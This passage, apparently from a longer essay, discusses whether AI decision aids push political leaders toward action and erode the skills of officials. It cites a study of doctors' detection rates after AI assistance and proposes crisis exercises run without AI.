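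Renic also fears that these systems encourage action for its own sake. Football goalkeepers facing a penalty nearly always dive, though they would sometimes do better to stand still. A system that keeps suggesting actions may similarly push a leader to act when waiting would be better. Renic wants governments to deliberately leave slack in the process so that people have time to weigh moral and political questions. He also wants them to test for the points at which officials lose the ability or inclination to overrule the machine.

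The argument is strongest against systems that return a score and weaker against a chatbot, because users can ask it what success would mean. Claude's memo on Iran covered much more than the battlefield, so AI does not always narrow the question. Ball's objections to the war in Vietnam were largely about whether the aim was worth the cost, and Johnson could have gotten the same question from a model. Renic would presumably reply that a leader who gets such questions from a machine will lose the habit of asking them himself.

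Nobody has measured whether that happens to political leaders. The nearest evidence comes from occupations in which people repeat a task often enough for researchers to see a change. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who looked for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without the aid afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but the result is consistent with Renic's argument.

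Leaders decide on war too rarely to develop a comparable skill, but their analysts and planners do this kind of work every day and could lose theirs. A leader who wants to question an AI assessment depends on them. Aviation faced the same problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the American regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Governments could run some of their crisis exercises without AI and compare what people notice in them with what they miss when they use it.
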